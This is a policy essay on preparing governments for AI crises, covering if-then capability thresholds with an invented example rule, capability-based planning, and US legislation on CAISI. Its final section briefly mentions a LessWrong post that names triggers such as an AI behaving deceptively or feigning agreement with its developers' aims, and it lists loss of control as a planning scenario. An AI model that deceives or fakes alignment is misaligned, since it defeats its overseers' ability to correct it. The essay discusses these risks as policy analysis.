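People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on such a plan. Those who think the capability is decades away expect the plan to require little more than the tests. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks with thresholds. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds are still largely qualitative, so people can still dispute whether a model has crossed one.

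Some evidence suggests that developers use these commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. These announcements don't show that the protections prevented any harm, and they cover only the results that companies chose to disclose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also warns that thresholds based on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates.

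### An example: models that find serious software flaws

Suppose officials want to act when a model can break into about a tenth of widely used programs without human help. The rule below is an invented example, and experts would need to review its numbers.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Testers give the model 50 widely used, fully updated programs and count how many it breaks into through a previously unknown flaw |
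| Threshold | Three of 50 leads to a second test on 200 other programs; 14 of 200 triggers the rule |
| Who confirms it | CAISI runs the second test, and the NSA checks a sample of the results |
| First action | The developer limits the model to organizations that repair software, and reports the flaws to the Treasury's clearinghouse |
| Deadlines | 14 days for the second test, during which the developer holds back any wider release; 24 hours for the first action |
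| End | After 60 days, unless CAISI publishes its reasons for a renewal; sooner if maintainers fix the most serious flaws or anyone can download an equally capable model |

The second test is there because chance has a large effect on small samples. A model that can break into exactly 10 percent of programs will succeed on five of 50 on average, but a threshold of five would miss it 43 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to three catches more of the dangerous models but also many weaker ones. The table shows the chance that the first action would apply to models of different abilities.

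| Rule | Model that can break into 4 percent of programs | 10 percent | 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at 5 of 50 | 5 percent | 57 percent | 98 percent |
| Act at 3 of 50 | 32 percent | 89 percent | Over 99 percent |
| Second test at 3 of 50; act at 14 of 200 | 1 percent | 84 percent | Over 99 percent |

These figures assume that the model has the same chance of success with every program and that the results are independent. Real programs differ, so a real test would be less predictable. Both kinds of error do harm. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

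The rule would have changed little about Anthropic's conduct in April 2026, because the company had already limited Mythos to organizations that build or maintain important software. It would have helped officials more by telling them who should check Anthropic's results, what to do next and when to stop. But the June order only lets the government invite developers to take part, so the rule would need either the developer's consent or a new statute.

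The provision about downloadable models is the most debatable. It prevents the government from keeping a useful tool from many defenders while attackers download an equivalent, but it also means the least careful developer could end the restrictions on everyone else. Mengesha describes a similar provision at Anthropic, which can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. As a compromise, officials could confirm that the downloadable model is equivalent before lifting the restriction.

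### Capability-based planning

An if-then rule covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do in many different crises. Britain's experience with pandemics shows why this could help. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

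Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapt the method to AI:

1. Collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, whether or not they are likely. The authors use four kinds of danger: AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological threats, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Within each, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations.
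2. List what a government might need to do, describing each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment".
3. For every scenario, ask whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. Then rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

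In the pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. If that result held up, a government could start on those two before deciding which risks it cared about most. The order changed under the rule that counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilizing institutions then qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so missing any one of them could make the whole response fail.

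The pilot is weak evidence about which capabilities matter. The team assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice and supplied the ratings itself. Mengesha and colleagues treat the numbers as illustrative. Their claim that governments can do this kind of planning is stronger, since Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. However, the pandemic example shows that a narrow plan failed without showing that a broad one would have worked.

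A long list of scenarios can also be weighted toward the last alarm. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used to build its list of capabilities, 12 involved terrorism. An American list drawn up in summer 2026 might similarly have had too many scenarios about software flaws.

The method would have helped on June 12 even if planners had never imagined Fable 5. If they had listed the ability to block a model's foreign users without cutting off Americans, they could have asked developers how long that would take. They would have learned that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice. Commerce could then have written a narrower letter or allowed time for such checks.

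Planners can prepare for a crisis without agreeing on when it will come. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defense planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies while arguing over their probability. The report recommends adding explicit triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. With such triggers, capability-based planning and if-then commitments complement each other, because the list of capabilities helps officials judge whether they could carry out the response they committed to.

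### Legislation

A statute can give an agency a task, a budget and a duty to report that continue after a president or director leaves. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 through 2032, compared with up to $10 million in 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At $250,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for 80 people and leave nothing for computing. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in its spending bills, because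 an authorization only sets a limit.

A month later, Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took up part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would put heavier duties on larger developers, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). These would give CAISI and Congress evidence that they now get only if companies volunteer it.

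Both bills were unlikely to pass. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Bills lapse if they do not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors then have to start again.

Congress could meet much of Kupor's objection by legislating the procedure and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency. A law could name the tester, guarantee its access to models, require a review of the thresholds every six months and make the agency report the results to Congress. The agency could then replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. But political appointees could also use this flexibility to weaken a threshold that a company disliked.

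Statutes seem better at preserving a division of responsibility than at getting work done on time. The Computer Security Act has kept civilian computer standards at NIST for almost four decades, but agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act of 2020.

### How the methods would have coped in 2026

The United States had not fully adopted any of these methods for AI when Mythos appeared, so any judgment about how they would have affected the year's failures is hypothetical.

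#### Disputed measurements

Anthropic and the administration disagreed in June about how dangerous the jailbreak of Fable 5 was. An if-then rule would have helped only if both had agreed in advance on the test and who would run it. Agreeing on a threshold is hard, and uncertainty about where it lies can discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a simulated climate disaster by together contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Developers and governments have more ways to communicate than players in a laboratory, but they have more to lose by acting first.

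Capability-based planning avoids part of this problem because a government can train staff or arrange access to models without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. It still needs a measurement when it has to use that staff or access. A statute could specify who makes that measurement, but it could not guarantee that the result is correct.

#### A leader who overrides the trigger

A president can replace an if-then rule in an executive order by signing another order, and a capability plan binds nobody. A statute is harder to ignore. The judge who blocked the ban on Anthropic relied partly on steps that Congress had required before the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. But a president who dislikes the result of one law can often use another, as the export controls showed. If Congress created a review process by law, it would need to specify whether officials could still restrict the same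 model by other means.

Publicity might make overrides less common. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies file their if-then plans before a crisis. Each plan would specify the trigger, the action and the resources behind it. Companies that failed to act when their trigger was met could forfeit a bond, and the quality of a company's plan could affect its eligibility for government contracts. These incentives would not work on a president, but a filed plan would at least show Congress and the courts what the government had said it would do. The registry might keep the plans confidential, which would protect sensitive details but weaken this effect.

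#### Missing staff

The example rule gives CAISI 14 days to test a model on 200 programs. If CAISI lacks the staff to do that, the government has to miss the deadline, accept the developer's own results or delay the release. Capability-based planning would reveal the shortage early, because it involves checking whether the government could use each capability in time, but it cannot fill the vacant posts. Legislation can fund those posts, but a cap on expert hires or low federal pay could still leave them empty.

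Staff shortages also make some thresholds better than others. A rule that depends on a few large, slow experiments may be scientifically sound but useless to an office that has to assess two models a month. Quick screening tests followed by a more demanding test, as in the example, would save specialists' time for the cases that need it.

#### Thresholds that go out of date

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of their release. They recommend tests that change regularly and question sets that developers cannot see. A test on fully updated software changes somewhat over time because maintainers keep fixing the flaws that earlier models found. But if every new model could meet the threshold by breaking into 14 of 200 programs, the rule would restrict all new models and no longer help officials decide which ones deserved attention.

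An old threshold can also be inconvenient but still correct. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or feigns agreement with its developers' aims. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of these triggers, and that companies should therefore pause development. Another reader could conclude that the triggers were too vague to justify a pause. Reviewers could tell outdated thresholds from inconvenient ones only if the people who set a threshold had recorded what harm they expected at that level. The reviewers could then check whether the harm had become less likely or people had simply grown used to the capability.
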